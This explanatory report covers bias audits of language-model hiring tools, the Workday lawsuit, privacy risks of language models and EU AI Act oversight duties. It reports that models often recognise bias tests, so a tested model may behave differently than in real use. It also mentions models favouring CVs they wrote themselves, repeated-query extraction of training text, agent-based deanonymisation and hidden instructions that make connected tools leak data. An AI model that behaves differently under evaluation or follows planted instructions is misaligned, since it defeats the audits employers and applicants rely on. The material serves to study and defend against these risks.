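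Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised CVs and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". A smaller test used 300 CVs with the same descriptions for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they were prompted to act as a senior expert.

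Vohra and Ravikiran found little evidence of bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The ranking data ruled out a penalty in hiring as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but were not precise enough to do so in lending or triage.

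Audits of sex bias outside the United States also have conflicting results. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked several mid-sized models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, five models scored matched candidates.

| Audit | What the models did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes-or-no callbacks, 14 models | White names +2.1 points in the 2023 model; no gap, or Black names up to +3.0 points, in later ones |
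| Wang and colleagues | Hiring choices, 29 models | After post-training: women +13%, Black candidates +8%, disabled candidates −6% |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimates, 5 models | Men +1.0% to +2.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings, decisions and rankings, 5 models | No significant difference |
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Choice between one man and one woman | Women get 1.4% to 87.3% of callbacks, depending on the model |
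| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Scores, 5 models | Women +0.16 points |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in training between 2023 and 2026 models. The task also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran point to a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues that found some groups ahead in hiring choices but behind in salary estimates. The way a profile reveals identity may matter too. Wang and colleagues stated it outright, while Gao and colleagues left the model to infer it from a name. Models also often recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what those had been for, the models described the obvious comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, and the disguised ones 2% of the time. An employer who tests a model with four copies of one CV under four names may learn only how it behaves when it is being tested.

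Most current models probably no longer favour White men. Many now seem to favour women and Black candidates slightly, and the newest may have very little preference either way. A vendor's certificate for one model on one task is weak evidence about a different model or task.

Some biases do not involve protected groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models prefer CVs they wrote to those by people or other models, when the quality of the content is held constant. This self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer gains an advantage that recruiters are unlikely to notice.

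Defenders of automated screening can fairly point out that human employers are worse. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The models' disability penalty was 6%. But a bias in a widely used model can disadvantage the same applicant at many employers rather than just one.

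### Choosing beside a biased model

The person who makes the final choice is supposed to correct for any bias in the tool. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers chose work histories of similar quality and simulated the AI's recommendations, so they knew exactly how biased each set was.

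Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when the simulated AI gave no recommendations or neutral ones. When its recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of decisions, depending on the condition. In the most extreme conditions, the AI recommended candidates from only one group. In the moderate conditions, its bias approximated that of real models, and participants' choices still followed it closely, whether it matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Previous hiring experience made no difference.

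Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations before choosing were 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The test helped somewhat, but the bias came from the recommendations, since participants had shown none when they worked alone.

The experiment was probably a harder test for reviewers than most real hiring. The candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the AI weren't choosing a worse one, and using a recommendation to break a tie is fairly reasonable. Nobody saw more than four scenarios, which is too few to notice a pattern. Still, a small bias affects decisions most when candidates are similar, and recruiters are often short of time.

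People did better in a study of a real recruitment platform. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the automatic ones, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. The two studies are compatible if recruiters do better when they look for candidates themselves than when they start from a machine's picks, but neither study tested that directly.

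### Why no single CV reveals the gap

Suppose a company's tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 240 of 1,000 from another. The second group's selection rate, 24%, is 80% of the first group's rate, 30%. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths guideline flags a selection process when one group's rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. This tool is exactly at that threshold, and shortlisting one fewer person from the second group would put it below.

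A recruiter could read all 2,000 CVs and find every decision defensible. Equal rates would require another 60 people from the second group on the shortlist, but nothing in the files identifies which 60. Even comparing each CV with an identical one under a different name would not help much. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the two names in a pair got the same answer in 94% of cases. Only the White name got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black name in 443. A reviewer who saw one of those 443 pairs might conclude that the model discriminated against White applicants.

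The gap becomes visible in the totals, provided that there are enough applicants. A standard check divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (0.30 − 0.24) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 3.0

Here 0.27 is the shortlisting rate for both groups together, and 0.73 is the share not shortlisted. By convention, statisticians start to doubt that chance explains the result when z is above about 2.

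| Applicants per group | Shortlisted | Ratio | z | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 and 12 | 0.80 | 0.7 | about 50% |
| 50 | 15 and 11 | 0.73 | 0.9 | about 36% |
| 450 | 135 and 108 | 0.80 | 2.0 | about 4% |
| 1,000 | 300 and 240 | 0.80 | 3.0 | about 0.3% |

The guideline and the statistical check can give different results. A small employer that shortlists 15 people from one group and 11 from the other fails the guideline, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. The large employer just passes with a gap that chance almost certainly doesn't explain. Gaps as small as those in the recent audits are even harder to detect. A difference of two percentage points around the same average rate would need about 3,800 applicants per group to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

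Combining different jobs to get a bigger sample can hide bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million real applications to 1,700 job postings. One vendor's tool, apparently an older kind of machine-learning system rather than a language model, screened them all. The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the postings, but 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a posting where the tool fell below the four-fifths line for their group. A tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance can look balanced overall. An employer with few applicants should therefore combine several years of applications for the same job rather than one year of applications for all jobs.

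The study also found that people who applied for several jobs screened by this vendor were rejected from all of them more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. Critics of homogenisation had predicted that a shared tool would have this effect, and no employer could have detected it from its own records alone.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit on automated hiring involves many of the same problems. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools. Some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had read the application. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have indicated his race. The judge rejected the claim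 of intentional discrimination but allowed one of disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. The standard at that stage is lenient, and the court examines the group more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group bringing the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anybody.

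Workday's defence relies partly on human oversight. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that "our customers maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process". It also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. If Wilson and colleagues' results carry over to real recruiters, a recommendation may have affected the outcome even when a human made the final decision. The results don't show that Workday's recommendations were biased.

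Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak because it uses statements from people who joined the lawsuit, and people who got the job had little reason to join. Shortlisting rates by age, with and without the feature, would be much better evidence for either side, but the court may have to decide without them.

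### The records that would show it

An employer that wants to find a gap has to start collecting records before anybody complains. It needs:

- each applicant's group, as the applicant reports it, in a file that neither the model nor the recruiter can see
- every application, including those that the tool ranked too low for anybody to open
- the tool's recommendation and the recruiter's decision as separate entries, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the recruiter corrected the tool or copied it
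- the job, the date, and the version of the model and the instructions, since an update can reverse the direction of a bias
- the qualifications that the job requires, because two groups of applicants may differ in experience for reasons unrelated to the tool

With these records, an analyst can compare rates for each job and then check whether differences in qualifications explain the gap. Someone at the systemic layer of oversight, such as a head of recruitment with a quarterly report, has to do this because a recruiter who handles applications one at a time never sees the totals.

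Paired tests can cover part of what the records miss. The employer runs its own past CVs through the tool with only the name changed. This requires no data about real applicants' race or sex, and it can detect smaller gaps. The employer should mix the altered CVs with ordinary ones of varying quality, so that the model is less likely to recognise a test. It should also plant a known bias in some of the data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to check that the analysis would find it.

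A company that hires a dozen people a year will not receive enough applications for the first method and may lack the staff for the second. It depends on its vendor, which can see how the same tool works for many customers. Before signing the contract, the company can ask the vendor for results by job and by group.

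## What privacy problems do these models bring into a business?

Language models bring four privacy problems into a business. They can repeat personal data from their training text, make false statements about real people, and infer private facts from harmless writing. Staff can also disclose sensitive data by pasting it into a model. For example, an employer may keep records of applicants' race, sex and disability to detect bias in a hiring tool, and sooner or later somebody will want to paste those records into a language model for analysis. A person who reviews the model's outputs has a good chance of stopping a false statement but almost no chance of stopping a disclosure, because pasted data has left the company before any output exists.

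### Text that a model can repeat

Memorisation means that a model gives an unusually high probability to a specific passage from its training text. Extraction means getting that passage out by prompting. A passage that appears hundreds of times in the training text is memorised because each repetition adjusts the model's weights in the same direction. Unusual passages can be memorised because they contain details that can't be predicted from a pattern, such as the digits of a phone number, so training can reduce the error only by fitting those particular details. A detail that appears once usually changes the weights too little to be memorised, and the model makes something up instead, as it does with birthdays.

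In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact training passages from GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that later work found more memorisation in larger models and of passages repeated more often. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting books from production language models* that by 2023 researchers could get training text out of ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts. They also tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and recovered long passages of published books, though most attempts produced a tenth of the book or less. None of this was personal data, and popular books are an easy case because people copy and quote them widely online. Still, the safeguards in those products did not reliably prevent the models from repeating training text.

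Measuring memorisation is difficult because a model can also produce text that it never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a method that others had used to extract a hockey player's famous quotation from a model. It worked equally well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. They therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training text of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 similar passages from later entries. They gave the model the beginning of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

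| Length of the continuation | Training passages repeated exactly | False-alarm rate, from the later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at ten tokens (seven to eight words) was therefore ordinary prediction. Studies that count short matches without such a comparison overstate memorisation.

Contact details seemed to leak much more in one test. For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training text of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023. When they prompted the model with the words before each item, it completed 13.6% of the items exactly. The rate was nearly 20% for email addresses but only about 3% for ordinary phone numbers.

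Luo, Chen and colleagues doubt that this kind of result shows memorisation in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026). If the prompt contains a person's name and their employer's website, anybody could guess the email address. In their tests of older open models in 32 languages, nearly all the successes came from prompts that already contained most of the answer, and the success rate fell almost to zero with other prompts. For many of the phone numbers, the prompt included a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

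However, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a counterexample: sending GPT-J-6B, another older model, 5,000 blank email headers with no names in them. The replies contained an average of 374 different real addresses over three runs. All of them came from the Enron emails, one company's correspondence, in which the same people write to each other repeatedly. The two findings are compatible if repetition matters most. Most people's details would then be hard to extract, but people whose details recur often in the training data would be exposed.

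The developers of the leading models of late 2026 don't publish the training text, so outsiders can't run these comparisons properly. When a company rents a model, the privacy risk falls mainly on strangers whose details were online. The risk becomes the company's own problem if the company trains a model further on customer files, where one customer's address may appear on every order.

A reviewer can catch some of the personal details a model has memorised. An employee who notices an unfamiliar email address in a draft usually can't tell whether the model memorised it or invented it, but should remove it either way. A simple program can also block any contact detail that isn't in the customer's file. A public chatbot that replies without review is harder to protect, because an attacker can keep asking. If a passage appears with probability p on each attempt, about 3/p attempts give a 95%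 chance of seeing it at least once. For a passage with a probability of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 attempts, which a script can make in an afternoon unless the chatbot limits how many questions each user can ask.

### False statements about real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons and had tried to kill a third (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025, the European privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, citing the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

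Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the complaint. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the answer identified Holmen because it gave his full name and some details that resembled his real life. In Jansen's account, whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. An answer that reads like a news report would presumably count, even though the crime in it is imaginary. Noyb had brought a milder case in Austria in April 2024 because ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for the group's founder, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals.

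An AI answer can also be false when every fact in it is true. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes how systems merge facts about different people or companies into one account. Two German courts have treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements its AI tools produced. Public figures there must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational".

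These disputes target the companies that run the AI services. A business that publishes a chatbot's answers is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its supplier, given the ruling against Air Canada. But an ordinary business is more likely to make this mistake internally. If it has two customers called Anna Berg, a summary may attribute one's unpaid bill to the other.

Reviewers help more with this problem than with any of the other privacy problems, because a person with the two customer files can compare them with the summary. The reviewer has to check the summary before anybody copies it into the customer's record, since the next employee to open that record will probably assume the summary is correct. A reviewer can't do anything about what a public chatbot tells other people about the same customer.

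### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can infer a private fact about someone even if the fact appears in neither the prompt nor its training text. It has learned associations between the way people write and their personal characteristics, so it may infer somebody's age, origin and neighbourhood from the combination of a regional spelling, a remark about the school run and a complaint about a tram line.

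Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested what GPT-4o would produce about ordinary people in the EU. In studies with 303 participants, the model gave 11 of 50 attributes with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour, languages and sexual orientation. Some of these are easy to guess, because a first name often reveals gender and a model that always guesses the most common sexual orientation will usually be right. The researchers point out that accuracy stayed high for less common traits, such as blue eyes, which are rarer worldwide than brown. But blue eyes are not unusual in much of Europe, so a stricter test would account for how common each trait is in the participant's own country.

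There is stronger evidence that models can work out who wrote anonymous posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts, including facts that the posts only implied. The researchers removed names, account handles and personal links, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4.

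The group acknowledged that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. It also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. A skilled investigator could use the same clues, but would need hours for each person. A company that removes the names from a staff survey before sharing it should therefore not assume that the answers are anonymous.

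A reviewer can delete an inference about a customer's health from a model's draft, such as "the customer seems to be recovering from an operation", but has no sentence to delete if the inference only changes the order in which the model ranks complaints. EU law gives people a separate right where a decision about them is solely automated. A reviewer also can't stop a manager from deliberately using a model to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint, so the company has to limit who can run such searches and how much text the model receives.

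### What staff paste in or connect

*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that prompts, uploaded documents, retrieved files and conversation logs can all contain personal or confidential information, even if nobody uses them for training. It cites 2025 guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. The guidance warns that people may tell chatbots too much and that logs may keep what they said.

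People may also read those logs. Constantin (September 2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to read them. An employee who pastes a draft contract into a personal account may therefore be exposing it to people outside the business.

Most counts of how often employees use unapproved tools come from companies that sell monitoring software and so have an interest in high numbers. An employer can learn more from its own network logs. Research on individuals suggests that telling staff to be careful won't be enough. Staufer and Morehouse cite studies in which people rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than email or social media, but still disclosed medical, financial and legal information. They also cite a 2025 survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues. Respondents judged whether sharing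 data was appropriate mostly by consent and anonymisation, and hardly at all by who received it. If employees think the same way, they may see little difference between the company's tool and their own account.

The difference is largely contractual. Terms vary by supplier, but these are typical:

| | Personal account | Business contract |
|---|---|---|
| Training on what users enter | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Off unless the customer agrees |
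| Retention | Often until the user deletes the chat, plus a period afterwards | A fixed period, which some customers can reduce to nothing |
| Access by the supplier's staff | May include quality review | Limited to stated purposes, such as investigating abuse |
| Use of personal data under the GDPR | The supplier decides on many of the purposes | The supplier acts on the customer's instructions |

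A good contract limits what the supplier may do with the text, but the supplier still has the text until the retention period ends. During that time, someone could steal it or a court could order the supplier to keep it longer. A supplier that promises not to train on customer data may still keep it, so a buyer should ask about training and deletion separately.

Connecting a tool to company files creates a different risk, because data can reach the wrong person without leaving the company. Suppose an assistant searches the personnel drive with an administrator's permissions. An employee asks how parental leave works, and the assistant quotes a colleague's application for it. Reviewing the output doesn't prevent this, because the employee who reads it is the person who shouldn't have seen it. The assistant should search only the files that the employee is already allowed to open. Hostile instructions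 hidden in a document can also cause a connected tool to send data outside the company.

### When the model itself counts as personal data

The GDPR plainly applies to a customer's name in a prompt. Whether it applies to a model's weights is less clear, because they are only numbers. If it does, storing or running the model is a use of personal data and needs a legal basis. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board about this in September 2024.

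Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

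Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every individual in the training data, so a low average rate of repetition isn't enough to show that a model is anonymous. Research on extraction suggests how an authority might apply the test. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract at a thousand queries a second, so nobody is reasonably likely to extract it that way. GPT-J-6B, by contrast, produced hundreds of real addresses in 5,000 attempts, so its developer would struggle to call it anonymous.

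Few deployers could run such tests. If the model retains personal data, the EDPB expects them to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed that data lawfully. A deployer should find out where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has found an infringement, and should investigate more thoroughly if its own use is riskier. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a public one, because fewer people can attack it. Even if the model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to the customer data that the company enters.

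### Why correction and erasure are hard

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in many circumstances, to have their data erased. An employee can find and delete a record in a database, but a language model has no such record. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes the model as holding statistical associations that link a person, a property and a value, for example Holmen, occupation and the name of a job. Before anyone can erase an association, they have to establish that the model holds it, which is difficult when the model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

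Removing data from a model is even harder. Patro and colleagues note that it may require retraining, which is very expensive, or "unlearning", a set of techniques for changing the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Unlearning is an immature field. According to Staufer and Morehouse, researchers still have trouble doing it at scale, proving that the information is gone and preventing it from coming back. Deleting a chatbot's "memories" in its settings doesn't help, because those settings control saved conversations and don't change the weights.

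Developers can filter the output instead. When a journalist later asked ChatGPT about Holmen, it gave a neutral answer about business owners with similar names, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. Noyb objects that the false data may still be inside the model. That is possible, and filters are often easy to get around. But the model may never have stored the murder story. It may have generated it from common patterns in crime reports, in which case there was no false record to erase and the developer could only make such answers less likely. In either case, a filter prevents most of the practical harm, although it does not prove that the data is gone.

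In the same research, 72% of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names. A business can offer its customers something close to that for the data it holds itself if it keeps their details in documents that the model looks up and doesn't train the model on those details. It can then correct or delete a document in the usual way.

### A complaint email, step by step

Suppose a customer emails the furniture retailer because a sofa has collapsed. She gives her name, address and ten-digit order number, along with her bank details for a refund. She also mentions that she is recovering from back surgery and teaches at the only school in her village.

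Before employees use a language model, the retailer needs a memorable rule about what they may enter. Employees may enter complaints only into the company's approved assistant, and they may not enter bank details into any language model. The rule will work better if the approved tool is at least as convenient as employees' own accounts, and if the company blocks the alternatives on work computers.

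Filtering software then replaces the name, address and account number with placeholders. Filters can remove harmless text and miss identifying details. Subramani and colleagues built a detector for American phone numbers that outperformed the previous best, but they estimated that only about 22% of the 1.3 million strings it flagged in a large collection of web text were real phone numbers. A similar filter might remove the order number, which the assistant needs, and leave in the mentions of the surgery and the village school, which together could identify the customer. The employee should delete the sentences that mention them, since the reply doesn't depend on those details.

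An assistant replying to a customer's complaint can only add information it has access to. It needs that customer's order and the returns policy, but not other customers' complaints. If it can't open those, it can't mix them up with this one.

The text now goes to the software vendor and then to the model developer, so the retailer needs terms that cover both companies. The terms should forbid training on the text, set a date for deleting it and restrict who may read the conversation. The retailer should also tell its customers that both companies receive the text. According to Constantin, Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects people's data has the duty to inform them.

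The employee reviewing the reply has nothing to read until this point. The draft contains an apology and an offer of a replacement, but it also mentions an earlier complaint that the customer never made. The employee checks the file, deletes that sentence and puts the customer's name back in before sending the reply. If the customer later asks the retailer to erase her data, the retailer may have to keep the invoice for tax purposes, but it can delete the email, the draft and its own logs, and instruct the vendor and the developer to delete their copies. If nobody has trained a model on the email, there is nothing to remove from the weights.

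## What does European Union law require of a company that uses a language model?

The employee who checked the reply about the collapsed sofa was following the retailer's own policy, and no EU law required the check. The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Most office uses, such as drafting letters, summarising meetings and answering questions about deliveries, are not high-risk.

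An AI system is high-risk in two situations. The first is when it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is when its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas. The entries that matter to most businesses are recruitment and the management of workers, checks on individuals' creditworthiness, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The list is exhaustive, so it does not cover a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, even to thousands of customers.

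Some duties apply to ordinary uses as well. A company must help its staff learn about AI and must label some of what it publishes. The GDPR covers personal data in prompts and restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own. Consumer and anti-discrimination law apply to a company's letters and decisions, whether a person or a language model drafted them.

### What an overseer must be able to do

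Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the deployer must receive the system in a state that enables the people assigned to oversight to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
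- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

The provider of a tool that scores job applicants might have to explain that a score of 82 does not mean an 82% chance of doing the job well. The screen would have to let a recruiter move an applicant up the list. The five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can do less for a simple tool. A warning about automation bias is easy to add but unlikely to be enough on its own, since experiments suggest that people who know about the bias still show it.

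The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. None of the five abilities requires a person to approve every output. A person on the loop, who watches the system and can step in, could have all five.

Article 14 requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person misses one false match in ten and they work independently, both will miss about one in a hundred, but if the second person tends to copy the first, the figure will be closer to one in ten. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or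 national law, and those are the settings in which a false match can do the most harm.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. These requirements are close to the conditions for intervention that Gaube and colleagues describe. A recruiter who understands the tool but has four minutes per vacancy is competent but lacks support, and a company that punishes recruiters for departing from the ranking has not given them authority.

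The two roles divide the main duties for a high-risk system like this:

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in the controls and specifies measures for the deployer | Assigns capable people and gives them time and authority |
| Instructions | Writes them, including the system's known limits | Follows them |
| Data | Checks the quality of training and test data | Makes sure that the data it enters are relevant and representative, where it controls them |
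| Logs | Designs the system to record events automatically | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Problems | Monitors the system after sale and corrects it | Monitors it in use, reports risks and suspends use if necessary |
| Information | Gives deployers what they need to know | Tells workers and the people whom the decisions concern |

An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts to use a high-risk system at work. It must also tell people, including job applicants, when a system of the kind listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Banks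 and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

The duty to keep logs is of limited help in detecting bias. For an employer with few vacancies, six months of logs will be too short a record to reveal a gap between groups, and the logs may not include the recruiter's final decisions. A company that wants to know whether its oversight works has to keep more records than Article 26 requires.

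Companies that breach either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### What changed in July 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The EU postponed both dates a week before the first deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the main reasons.

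| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation, including a weaker duty to train staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking, for AI generators that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |

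Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the regulation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May. That date is probably a mistake, because the text in the Official Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the entry in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives 8 July as the date of signature, which is also the date in the regulation's title. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it came into force three days later.

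If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The relevant sale is the provider's first of that type and model, so a copy that an employer buys in 2029 can still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. A vendor of hiring software therefore has a reason to release its product before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. That may be hard for products built on language models, because developers withdraw old models, and replacing a product's model could well count as a significant change.

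The regulation also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to do their best to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, what the system is for and whom it affects. The lawmakers said that the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones.

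A furniture retailer could probably comply by giving support staff a short course on the model's fabrications, returns policies and what they must not paste into the assistant. Forwarding the supplier's manual would be harder to defend, because the manual isn't tailored to the staff or their work. The Commission has to publish practical examples, which should make the minimum requirement clearer.

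The missing standards matter because they would turn broad phrases such as "effectively overseen" into specific requirements that engineers can build to and auditors can check. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the Official Journal has cited. According to European Parliament Research, only one existed as of October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

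That one standard is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. No harmonised standard on human oversight exists yet. A deployer can ask for a certificate for its vendor's management system, but that would be little evidence of whether a recruiter can spot a bad ranking.

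### A reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Vendors of hiring and credit tools often point out that a person makes the final decision, but a recruiter who approves each result does not change the tool's intended purpose. The Commission requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so a provider cannot use that oversight to avoid the high-risk rules.

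The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

A provider of a system in Annex III can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does one of four limited jobs:

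- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the grade that each pupil is applying for
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed text
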